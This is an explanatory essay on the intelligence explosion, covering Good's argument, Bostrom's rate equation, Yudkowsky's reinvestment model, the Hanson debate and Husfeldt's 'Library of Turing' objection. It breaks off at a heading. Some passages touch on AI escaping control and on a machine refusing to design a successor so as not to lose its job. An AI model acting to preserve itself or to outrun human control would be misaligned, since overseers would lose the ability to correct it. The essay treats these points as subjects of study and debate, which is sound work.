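# The Intelligence Explosion and the Objection That Superintelligence Is Too Hard to Find

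## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines take over the work of making machines more intelligent, and progress speeds up until they far surpass human intelligence. Somebody builds a machine that is good at designing machines, it designs one that is even better at this, and the cycle repeats. Most of the debate has been about how soon this might happen and how dangerous it would be. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) raised a different doubt in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"). He thinks that a program far more intelligent than any human is possible, but that it may be so rare among all possible programs that nobody will ever find it.

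### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

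In 1962, B. V. Bowden told British television viewers that building a machine with the intelligence of a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build that machine, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, though he offered no evidence for the factor of two. He thought Bowden had overlooked what would happen after that.

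Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described much the same process in steps. The first machine would have the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton a small percentage more. People would then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it is put together, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected science to develop explosively from then on, far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but by 1965 he said only that the machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without it. This suggests that Good had little idea how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't refute the argument.

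### The words, and where the idea went next

The term *superintelligence* has mostly replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at long division, but it doesn't qualify because its ability is too narrow. Husfeldt describes a superintelligence as something that would outperform the best human brains at scientific creativity, common sense and social skills.

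*Recursive self-improvement* happens when an AI system improves itself or designs a better successor, and the improved system or successor then does the same. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates until the system is far beyond human intelligence. Good considered both self-improvement and the design of successors. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he answers that the machine could gradually improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment.

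A *seed AI* is an initial AI able to understand and improve its own design. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Good's explosion started with a machine that already outperformed every human at everything, but a seed AI can start out much less capable, as long as it is good enough at improving itself. People would then not have to build the superintelligence themselves.

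The idea is older than Good's name for it. Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added that each generation of machines might create the next "on a still-shorter time scale", and called the event the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast Good's thesis as a question about how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Husfeldt's essay reviews, followed in 2014.

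### Three claims

People who discuss the intelligence explosion tend to run three claims together:

1. A program far beyond human intelligence exists, somewhere among all possible programs.
2. People, or machines that people build, can find such a program.
3. Finding it would be an accelerating process, in which each system speeds up the work on the next.

Chess shows how these claims differ. In 1900, a program that could beat every human player already existed in the sense of the first claim, because some sequence of symbols would have done it on a suitable computer. Nobody could have written that sequence down, and there was no computer to run it on. By 1997, IBM's engineers had found such a program, and their machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So for chess the first two claims are true. The third is false for Deep Blue, which could only play chess and so could not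 design its successor.

An intelligence explosion requires each generation of programs to shorten the time it takes to build the next. Suppose that people take ten years to write the first superintelligent program, that this program takes five years to write a better one, that the better one takes two and a half, and that the time keeps halving. The sum of these times never exceeds twenty years, so every later generation, however many there are, arrives within twenty years of the start. If each generation takes ten years instead, the programs still improve, but there is no explosion.

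Good's argument supports the third claim. He took the first two for granted, at least for the first machine. He begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine, which doesn't show that one can be built, and he said he would not suggest a blueprint. He said a little more about whether such machines could exist in 1962, when he considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling that would leave computers "fantastically useful" for retrieving information but never much good at original thought. He called it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling, but didn't elaborate.

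The argument gives some support to the second claim once the first machine is running. From then on, the search for better designs is carried out by a machine that designs better than any person, which is a decent reason to expect it to find some. The argument gives no reason to think that people will build the first machine.

Even the third claim needs more support than Good gave it. "Better" might mean only slightly better, and the next improvement might take far more work than the last. Yudkowsky, who defends the explosion, describes a contrary case that he calls the "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that an AI which puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only log(*w*) units of improvement. It reinvests those and gets log(*w* + log(*w*)). With a million units of work and logarithms to base 2, the first round returns about 19.93 units, and reinvesting them raises the figure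 by about 0.00003. The process has all but stopped after one step, even though every step was an improvement. According to the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, an explosion requires that an increase in a system's intelligence yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, a condition that Good didn't establish.

### Programs, strings and searches

The second claim is about a search, so it helps to know what there is to search through.

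A program is a string of symbols, in the same way that a sentence is a string of letters. Husfeldt's example, in the old AI programming language Lisp, is 23 symbols long counting the spaces:

`(print "Hello, world!")`

A computer that runs Lisp displays "Hello, world!" when given this string. Without the last bracket, the program doesn't work. Chess programs and web browsers are much longer strings of the same kind. If a superintelligence is possible as a program, it is also a string, presumably a very long one.

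A *search space* is the set of all candidates among which a search must find one that works. Here the candidates are programs, so the space contains every string up to some length, nearly all of them gibberish. Such spaces grow very fast as the maximum length increases. With an alphabet of only four letters, there are 4 strings of length 1. Each can be followed by any of the four letters, so there are 16 strings of length 2, and 4ⁿ of length *n*. The last column below is based on checking one string per second.

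| Length of string | Number of strings | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 16 | 16 seconds |
| 3 | 64 | about a minute |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 12 days |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 35,000 years |

This growth is exponential because every extra letter multiplies the total by the same number. Faster computers therefore help little. A machine that checks a million strings a second gets through all the strings of length 20 in under two weeks, but that is only ten letters more than a machine a million times slower could manage in the same time. Real programs use a bigger alphabet, which makes the gain even smaller. With the 128 characters that Husfeldt allows for Lisp, the same millionfold increase in speed adds fewer than three characters.

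Checking every string in turn is called *exhaustive search*, and it is only one way to search. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. A thief who knows nothing about the lock starts at 0000 and works upwards, and in the worst case he tries all 10,000. From each failure he learns only that one combination is wrong.

Now suppose the lock is badly made, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit. The thief turns the first dial until it clicks, leaves it there, and moves on to the second. He needs to try at most 40 positions. This step-by-step improvement works because he can tell when a combination is partly right. A search space has *structure* when the quality of one candidate helps show where better ones lie. Structure matters more as the problem grows. On a lock with 20 dials, a thief who tries every combination might need 100 billion billion attempts,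 while one who listens for clicks needs to try at most 200 positions.

A locksmith may need neither method. She knows how locks of this type work, so she takes off the back plate, sees where the notches are and sets the dials correctly the first time. Programmers also rely partly on this kind of design from understanding. To write a web browser, they design what they understand rather than generating random strings, then test it and improve it in steps, because nobody gets a browser right by thought alone.

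Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to come from a mixture of this kind. People would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. They would work out the details of the design by successive approximation, using theory and experiment, and then teach the machine much as one teaches a child. His plan did not involve exhaustive search. He left it to the people who would try this approach to find out whether it could produce a superintelligence.

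### The dispute

Husfeldt accepts the first of the three claims and doubts the second. He pictures all possible programs as volumes in a gigantic library and believes that one of them describes a mind vastly superior to every human brain. He says it would be smug to suppose that evolution on Earth has already produced the best possible problem-solver. But he sees no reason to think that anyone will find that volume. Exhaustive search is hopeless, and though he grants that there are other ways to search, he doubts that anybody knows one that leads to a superintelligence. He admits that he may be wrong, and that he is staking the future of human civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he cannot define. Bostrom and Yudkowsky take the prospect of success seriously enough to want people to prepare for it now. The third claim has little bearing on this disagreement, because if nobody finds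 a first program, there is nothing to accelerate.

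## Why did Bostrom and Yudkowsky think one plausible?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote much more about what a self-improving machine would do than about how anyone would find a way to build one. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says that most of the book is about what happens after the breakthrough. He thinks it somewhat likely that the breakthrough will come this century, but doesn't claim to know. So their case for an intelligence explosion mostly supports the third claim, that progress would accelerate once a suitable machine existed.

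### Several paths

Bostrom describes five ways people might reach superintelligence. They might write an artificial intelligence, or scan a human brain and run a copy of it as software. They might improve human brains biologically, for instance by choosing among embryos, or connect brains to computers. They might also improve the networks and organisations through which people think together, so that humanity as a whole gets smarter.

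Having several paths matters because an obstacle on one need not block the others. Even if today's programmers can't find the right design for an AI, geneticists might still raise the intelligence of the next generation. Some of those smarter people would go into AI research and might succeed where their parents failed. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is unreachable therefore has to explain why every path would fail.

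The paths are less independent than this makes them sound. If people connect brains to computers, Bostrom expects most of the intelligence to end up in the computer, so they would face much the same problem as AI programmers. The biological paths also look too slow for an explosion. Better diet has already produced most of the gains it can outside the poorest countries. Embryo selection might bring larger gains, but every child has to grow up before doing any research, and progress gets harder once geneticists have used the best existing gene variants. People already put a vast effort into making organisations work better, and Bostrom guesses that this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. If there is an explosion, he expects it to come from machines.

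### What machines have that brains lack

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, though one machine could be all three. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees.

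Speed is the easiest advantage to put a number on. Yudkowsky points out that neurons run at about 200 steps per second. Computer processors perform billions of operations per second, and at two billion the ratio is ten million. A brain makes up for much of this difference by running about a hundred billion neurons at once, so the ratio doesn't imply that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. But in one second a person can complete at most a couple of hundred steps that each depend on the one before, while a machine can complete vastly more.

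Machines can also be bigger than human brains, because a baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. And machines are easy to copy. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer, and the next one takes just as long. If a company has a program that is a good engineer, it can have a thousand of them as soon as it has the computers to run them. Bostrom remarks that no economy has ever had workers whom managers could copy, reset and run at different speeds. He is writing about software copies of human brains, but the same would be true of AI programs.

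Programmers can also open a program and change it. Yudkowsky describes brains as "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code running on tiny noisy filaments". This advantage looks smaller than it did in 2013, because trained neural networks have also turned out to be hard to read. Still, researchers can copy a network, change the copy and test whether the change helped, which they can't do with a human brain.

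In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, cheap and plentiful machine intelligence would speed up most kinds of research, including research on machine intelligence.

### Bostrom's rate equation

How quickly would a machine improve? Bostrom splits this question in two. *Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by quality, so that an hour from a good engineer counts for more than an hour from a bad one. *Recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement: the higher it is, the less a given effort achieves. Then:

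Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

He calls this equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its quantities. As it stands, it is close to a definition, because anyone who knows the effort and the rate of improvement can calculate the recalcitrance. Progress might be fast because a lot of skilled work is going in or because the improvements are easy, and the equation is useful mainly for separating these two reasons.

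Recalcitrance can go up and down during a project. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go in quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are quick again because few places are left to try.

Bostrom thinks it very unsafe to assume that a machine gets harder to improve as it approaches and passes human ability. Programmers might lack one key insight for years, and when somebody has it, the system could jump from below the human level to far above it. Progress might also be hidden. An AI might have two parts, a set of specialised tricks and a general reasoner, and always use whichever gives the better answer. Say, with invented numbers, that the tricks score a constant 50, while the reasoner starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month. For four months the AI as a whole scores 50, and its builders seem to be making no progress. In the fifth month it scores 60,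 and it gains 10 points every month after that, although nobody is working any harder.

People may also misjudge how far apart human intellects are. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the "village idiot" and Einstein seem far apart to us but are almost the same point on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. Observers who regard everything below the village idiot as dumb would miss most of an AI's progress and be startled when it covered the short remaining distance to Einstein.

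A system can also improve without better algorithms. Its owners can give it more or faster hardware, or it can acquire more knowledge. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. Within a few weeks it has mastered everything in the Library of Congress and knows far more than any human. Developers have since trained language models on an enormous amount of text, and no takeoff followed within weeks. This doesn't quite test Bostrom's example, because these models acquired their understanding from the reading itself, so there was no stage at which they read well but knew little.

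A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, the part of an online reading group that covered this chapter, found the case for a fast takeoff weak. The commenter objected that extra reading and extra hardware are one-off gains, and that both had probably been used up already. On this view, the argument has to rest on the fraction's numerator, a huge increase in optimization power.

Bostrom expects such an increase. A project that looks promising attracts money and people. Later the system starts to help, and eventually it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, each improvement to the system also adds substantially to the effort that goes into the next one.

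Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long the machine takes to go from human level to superintelligence. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He admits that anything faster than a slow takeoff has no precedent "outside myth and religion". But he thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, largely because of the feedback after the crossover.

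### An example with numbers

Bostrom illustrates the feedback with a system whose capability doubles every 18 months while outside effort stays constant. The rate equation is d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance.

Steady doubling means that the rate of improvement is proportional to the level already reached:

d*I*/d*t* = *aI*, with *a* = ln 2 / 18 ≈ 0.0385 per month

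If the constant outside effort *O* is 1, recalcitrance *R* must equal 1/(*aI*). Doubling the system's capability then halves recalcitrance, so the same effort produces twice as large an improvement.

Now let the system take over the work, with an effort that grows in proportion to its own intelligence, so that *O* = *I*. If recalcitrance goes on falling as before, the equation becomes:

d*I*/d*t* = *aI*²

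If *I* starts at 1, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *at*). The first doubling takes 13 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 1/*a*, or about 26 months, at which point *I* becomes infinite. If people also keep up their old effort alongside the system, so that *O* = 1 + *I*, the first doubling takes seven and a half months and *I* becomes infinite after 18.

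This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nothing becomes infinitely intelligent, and physical limits would break the pattern at some point. The result comes from assuming that recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/*I* after the system has taken over. The table shows what happens if recalcitrance changes in other ways. In every column, the system does all the work, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance starts at the same value.

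| Capability reached (start = 1) | Recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises as *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 months | 18 months | 26 months |
| 4 | 19 months | 36 months | 78 months |
| 8 | 23 months | 54 months | 182 months |
| 1,024 | 26 months | 15 years | about 2,200 years |
| infinite | 26 months | never | never |

In the middle column, the machine has taken over all the work of improving itself, and it still doubles every 18 months, as it did when people did the work. So self-improvement alone is not enough to produce an explosion.

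Bostrom's starting point is also questionable, because he infers falling recalcitrance from steady doubling under constant effort, but effort in the computer industry has grown enormously. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* draws on a study of industries in which costs fell exponentially. In many of them, production doubled faster than costs halved, which suggests that growing effort was behind much of the progress. If effort on a system and its capability both double every 18 months, then recalcitrance has been constant, and the middle column is the right one. David Thorstad and Sebastian Benthall later criticized the growth assumptions as well.

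### Small targets in large spaces

Yudkowsky starts by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He uses "optimization" to mean hitting a small target in a large search space. Hardly any of the ways to arrange a car engine's parts give a working engine, yet engineers find one that does. Deep Blue similarly found winning lines of play against Kasparov, but it could do this only in chess. The term "cross-domain" distinguishes human intelligence from such narrow abilities. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

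He measures the size of the target in *bits*. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of all candidates that are at least as good as the one the search found. A search achieves 1 bit if half of all candidates are at least as good as its result, and 10 bits if only one in 1,024 is. Drawing candidates at random takes 1,024 draws on average to get a 10-bit result, and each further bit doubles that number.

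Opening the 20-dial lock takes about 66 bits of optimization whether the thief listens for clicks or tries every combination, because bits describe only the result. In Yudkowsky's terms, the thief who listens is a far more efficient optimizer, because the number of tries is part of the resources used and he needs far fewer.

The number of bits depends on which candidates one counts and how one ranks them, and there is no agreed way to do either for something like a scientific theory. Yudkowsky grants that the measure doesn't correspond very directly to most of what historians or anthropologists can observe, and he suggests thinking about the intelligence explosion in terms of quantities that do.

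He regards natural selection as an optimizer too, because it has produced organisms that are extremely unusual among all possible arrangements of DNA. It did so slowly and without foresight. By the standard formulas he uses, a new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of size *N*. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage is therefore lost about 94 times out of 100, and when it survives, it needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million.

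Foresight would help more than speed. If mutation B is useful only to animals that already have mutation A, A has to become common before selection favours B. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times, probably because half a wheel is of little use to an animal. An engineer can picture the whole wheel and then make the parts. Yudkowsky concludes that improving a mind should generally be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection, though natural selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years. He notes as an exception that engineers have not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself, although self-reproduction appeared very early in nature.

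### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky worked out much of his view in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, through a series of blog posts in late 2008. They later collected the posts in a book, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. In the posts, Yudkowsky distinguished several ways progress can speed up.

A *cascade* is a chain in which one development opens the way to the next. Among our ancestors, a better understanding of other people may have led towards language, and language may have increased the advantage of being clever. A *cycle* is a step whose output sets off the same step again, as when neutrons from one split atom split others. An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that shortens the search for solutions to a whole class of problems. Yudkowsky reserved *recursion* for a mind redesigning its own design methods.

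A program that can improve itself won't necessarily keep improving. An optimizing compiler rewrites other programs so that they run faster. A programmer can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler. But the new compiler makes the same rewrites as the old one, only more quickly, so running it on itself again achieves nothing more. To keep improving, an AI would have to get better at finding improvements, not just faster at making the ones it already knew.

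In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as an investment of intelligence that returns more intelligence. To show why the size of the return matters, he uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. A reaction fades when *k* is below 1, because each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and grows when *k* is above 1. Fermi had worked out that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and he held the reaction back with rods that absorb neutrons. When his team pulled the last rod far enough out, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. They stopped it after 28 minutes, when it had doubled 14 times and grown more than 16,000-fold.

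In Fermi's pile *k* was only 1.0006, which was enough for the reaction to grow, but the delay between generations mattered just as much. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction had to wait for them in order to grow. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories before each improvement would be slowed in the same way. One that can rewrite its own code, or rent more computers the same day, could improve much faster.

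Yudkowsky uses the pile to set out three possibilities. In the first, *k* is well below 1 and self-improvement dies out. In the second, *k* is slightly above 1 and growth looks like a faster version of today's economy. In the third, *k* is far above 1 and the loop is short, which is the intelligence explosion. He says he isn't arguing by analogy, and that we can't learn anything about minds from uranium. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate *k* in advance, but nobody can do that for AI.

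### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky uses the evolution of the human brain as evidence on returns. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in intelligence comes from better wiring, or in his terms better algorithms. Selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if size were all that mattered, human intelligence should have evolved in much less time.

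He then argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth very little to the animal, its descendants would end up with slightly smaller brains and the energy would go elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He argues that this shows extra thinking was worth the energy it used, and that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable.

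The timing of human evolution supports the same conclusion. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically on the way from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a small brain, through *Homo erectus* to modern humans. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who puts the first interval at 3.2 million years and the second at 1.8 million, and asks how anybody knows that the two contained similar amounts of cognitive progress. He answers that brain size plotted against time looks like a straight line or a slightly steeper curve, and that tools and campfires seem to fit the same pattern. He describes part of this answer as hand-waving, which seems fair.

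A better objection is that cleverness may have mattered more and more to survival as our ancestors came to depend on it, so that stronger selection made up for the rising difficulty of improving the brain. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably did increase. But a mutation with a very small benefit is almost always lost, however long one waits. Human evolution did not come close to a halt, as it would have if improvements to the brain had become tiny.

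If he is right about all this, recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is constant, because steady effort produced steady progress. If the AI's own intelligence then replaces natural selection, capability keeps doubling at regular intervals, as in the middle column of the table. The length of those intervals depends on how much better an AI is at redesigning minds than natural selection was, and we can't learn that from fossils. But the evidence does count against the view that minds below or near our level must become exponentially harder to improve.

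Yudkowsky also considers whether human success came from something that can happen only once. People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but people also have language, writing and a population of billions. A single human who grew up alone would not get far. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to pass on knowledge, and a smarter machine couldn't cross it again. He replies that humans may be barely past that threshold, since they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another, as AIs might. He then counters his own reply by suggesting that the first step across may have brought most of the benefit.

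### Hanson's objection

Hanson also expected AI to transform the economy. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years among farmers and 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Hanson was willing to consider growth that most economists would find absurd, but he doubted that one project would leap ahead of everyone else.

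Hanson thinks an intelligent system is mostly a large collection of small tools and pieces of knowledge, each useful for a limited range of tasks. Nobody acquires such a collection all at once. Different groups invent different tools, then sell them or copy them from one another, and a group that finds a good one gains a modest, temporary lead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this process to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over a long period.

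Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected "a fast, local increase in capability", in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He expected this event, which he called "FOOM", to leave one AI far smarter than anything else around.

Yudkowsky's main reply to Hanson depends on whether improvements spread between AI projects. When he wrote his 2013 report, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3. China was catching up because it could import knowledge that others had produced, whereas chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors because genes for better brains did not pass between species. Yudkowsky leaned towards the view that AI projects would be more like species than countries, because AI systems of the time were so different that a trick found in one was often useless in another, and the leading projects might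 keep their best results secret. If self-improvement is fast enough, even a lead of seven days could become too large for other projects to close.

Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's reliance on past growth. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it with the steady improvement of computer chips, and each thought his own comparison obvious. Yudkowsky took their disagreement as a sign that AI was too unlike anything earlier for such comparisons to be very useful. This is a good point against Hanson's exact numbers, but it does less to support Yudkowsky's own view, since it applies equally to comparisons with the evolution of apes.

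Chess programs improved faster once their developers began to publish the code and borrow from one another, as Hanson would have predicted. By 2013, Yudkowsky had said that this moved him "significantly" towards regarding Hanson's scenario as possible, though he still expected one project to win.

Both men were partly wrong about how AI would develop. Large language models fit poorly with the idea that builders must collect abilities one small tool at a time, because a single training method gives a model many abilities at once. But no project has so far pulled far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky has said that these systems needed far simpler designs than he had expected, and that he underestimated how much they would gain from computing power alone. He now thinks AI may reach or pass the human level before any recursive self-improvement begins.

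### The restatement of 2025

In the older scenario, as Byrnes describes it in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. He says this scenario was most popular a decade or two ago. By 2025 large companies ran the leading AI projects, and Yudkowsky restated his case to reflect that in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares.

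The book is mainly about the danger of superintelligence, but it begins by arguing that superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it towards an outcome. Steering is much the same idea as hitting small targets, though they don't measure it with logarithms. They also repeat the hardware argument that machines can be faster than brains and easier to copy. They still include an AI that builds smarter AIs as one way events could move very quickly. But the argument depends on this less than it did in 2008, because companies are already working hard to make their systems more capable and might reach superintelligence with or without a sudden explosion.

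### Where the first machine would come from

Bostrom expects a seed AI to improve at first mostly through trial and error, by acquiring information, and with help from its programmers. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to design new algorithms. It might reach that stage by becoming fairly intelligent in general, or by becoming very good at one relevant subject such as computer science. He also thinks researchers could combine ideas from brain science with purely artificial methods, though he doesn't say which methods. He warns that there may be little sign of progress, and that the search might seem "lost in dense jungle" until a breakthrough reveals that the goal is only a few steps away. That could be true, but it means that a long run of failures would be weak evidence against his view.

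In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky suggested three ways an intelligence explosion might start. Researchers might make a basic discovery that lets an AI understand and redesign more of itself. A large population of self-modifying programs, with a test to select the best, might produce several short runs of improvement and then one that doesn't stop. Or somebody with a lot of money might run existing algorithms on far more computing power than anybody had used before.

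He also tried to estimate how capable the first machine would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. An improved compiler would be too weak. At the upper end, he put an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and able to think along many lines at once. If even that AI couldn't improve its own design, human researchers couldn't either. His best guess was well between the two, but he admitted that it rested mostly on ignorance.

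The guess that an intelligence explosion could happen depends on a trade-off between how cleverly a search chooses designs and how many it tries. An AI might have worse ideas than a human computer scientist but test many more of them. It might try far fewer designs than natural selection did but choose them better. It could also use each improvement at once in its next search, whereas natural selection couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to improve human DNA. Researchers keep building systems that go beyond every earlier combination of cleverness and number of tries. None had set off an explosion by 2013, so Yudkowsky gave the next such system much less than a 50% chance of doing so. He thought it much more likely that some later system would.

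He also allowed for a less favourable case, in which an AI below the human level might be no better at improving AIs than a mouse would be at improving mice. People would then have to do all the work until they found a way to build a machine that could do computer science as well as they could, and the explosion could not start before then. Nothing in the report rules this out.

Yudkowsky and Soares can be more specific, because by 2025 companies had a method for building AIs. They describe AIs as grown, not crafted. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers and show it examples. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then nudges each number in the direction that makes the network's answers slightly better. After repeating this an enormous number of times, the engineers have a program that none of them fully understands or could have written.

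## Why might the program be impossible to find?

Husfeldt doubts that anybody can find a superintelligence to build, but he agrees with much of Bostrom's book. He thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous even if it obeyed every order, like the enchanted broom in Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which keeps fetching water after the tub is full because the apprentice's order wasn't precise enough. He adds that a superintelligent broom would probably have killed the apprentice and put his body in the tub, since a body is 70 per cent water. He also agrees that rival companies or armies would have little reason to stop building such a system.

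### Minds as programs

Husfeldt sees *functionalism* as an unstated assumption behind Bostrom's book, and accepts it for the sake of argument. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on what a brain does, not on what it is made of. On this view, a close enough computer simulation of a brain's chemistry would itself be a mind, with experiences and a will. Questions about intelligence then become questions about computation.

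A reader who rejects functionalism can still follow the rest of the argument, because it requires only a program that gives the answers Einstein would have given. The program could be asked for 5 + 5, its opinion of Brahms, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Its capability doesn't depend on whether it actually enjoys Brahms.

Nobody knows what such a program would look like. Husfeldt suggests that most of it might be a map of the connections between Einstein's neurons. Biologists have had such a map for a roundworm with 302 neurons since the mid-1980s. Einstein's brain was vastly bigger, but Husfeldt doesn't find the idea absurd in principle.

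### Three libraries

Husfeldt uses the Library of Babel, from a 1941 short story by Jorge Luis Borges, to picture where the program would be. The library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line, in a 25-character alphabet that includes the space. Each book therefore has 1,312,000 characters, and there are 25^1,312,000 books, a number with about 1.8 million digits. One of them contains *Hamlet*, and more than 31 million others differ from that one by a single character. Nearly all the rest are gibberish, which drives the librarians to despair.

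Putting the books in alphabetical order wouldn't help much, as the mathematician Olle Häggström explains in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015), a blog post replying to Husfeldt. A reader would choose a building by the first letter, a floor by the second, and so on through all 1,312,000 letters, so the directions to a book would be as long as the book. In this sense, anybody with a word processor already has the whole library, but has to type out a book to find it.

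The philosopher Daniel Dennett adapted the idea to biology in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). His Library of Mendel holds every possible DNA sequence up to some length, which Häggström puts at ten billion letters. DNA has only four letters, but the sequences are so long that this library is larger than Borges's.

Dennett calls a number *Vast* if it is, roughly, far greater than the number of elementary particles in the observable universe. He calls a set of books in the Library of Babel *Vanishing* if only one in a Vast number of the library's books belongs to it. A set can be both Vast and Vanishing, such as the set of all books that open with one particular sentence of 100 characters. The number of these books is Vast because the other 1,311,900 characters can be anything. But they make up only one in 25^100 of the library's books, or about one in 10^140, while the observable universe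 is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms. Someone who took books off the shelves at random would almost certainly never find one.

In Husfeldt's own Library of Turing, the books contain program code, and every room has a computer to run it. One book contains the "Hello, world!" program. Another contains "Etaoin shrdlu", which isn't a program. A third contains Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate conversation by rephrasing the user's sentences. If a user types that his cat hates him, Eliza returns a question about why he thinks so. The library contains every algorithm, so it also contains the Einstein program.

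Husfeldt infers that the library also contains a program better than Einstein, because evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible problem-solver in a few million generations. This isn't a proof, and it suggests only that some program is better than Einstein, not that one is far better. But the library also contains a program that runs a thousand Einsteins and lets them confer, and on a fast enough computer that would be a formidable scientist. I think most people who accept that the Einstein program exists will accept that a superintelligent one does too. Husfeldt calls the superintelligent program a monster because of what Bostrom expects to happen if somebody finds it.

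### How far exhaustive search gets

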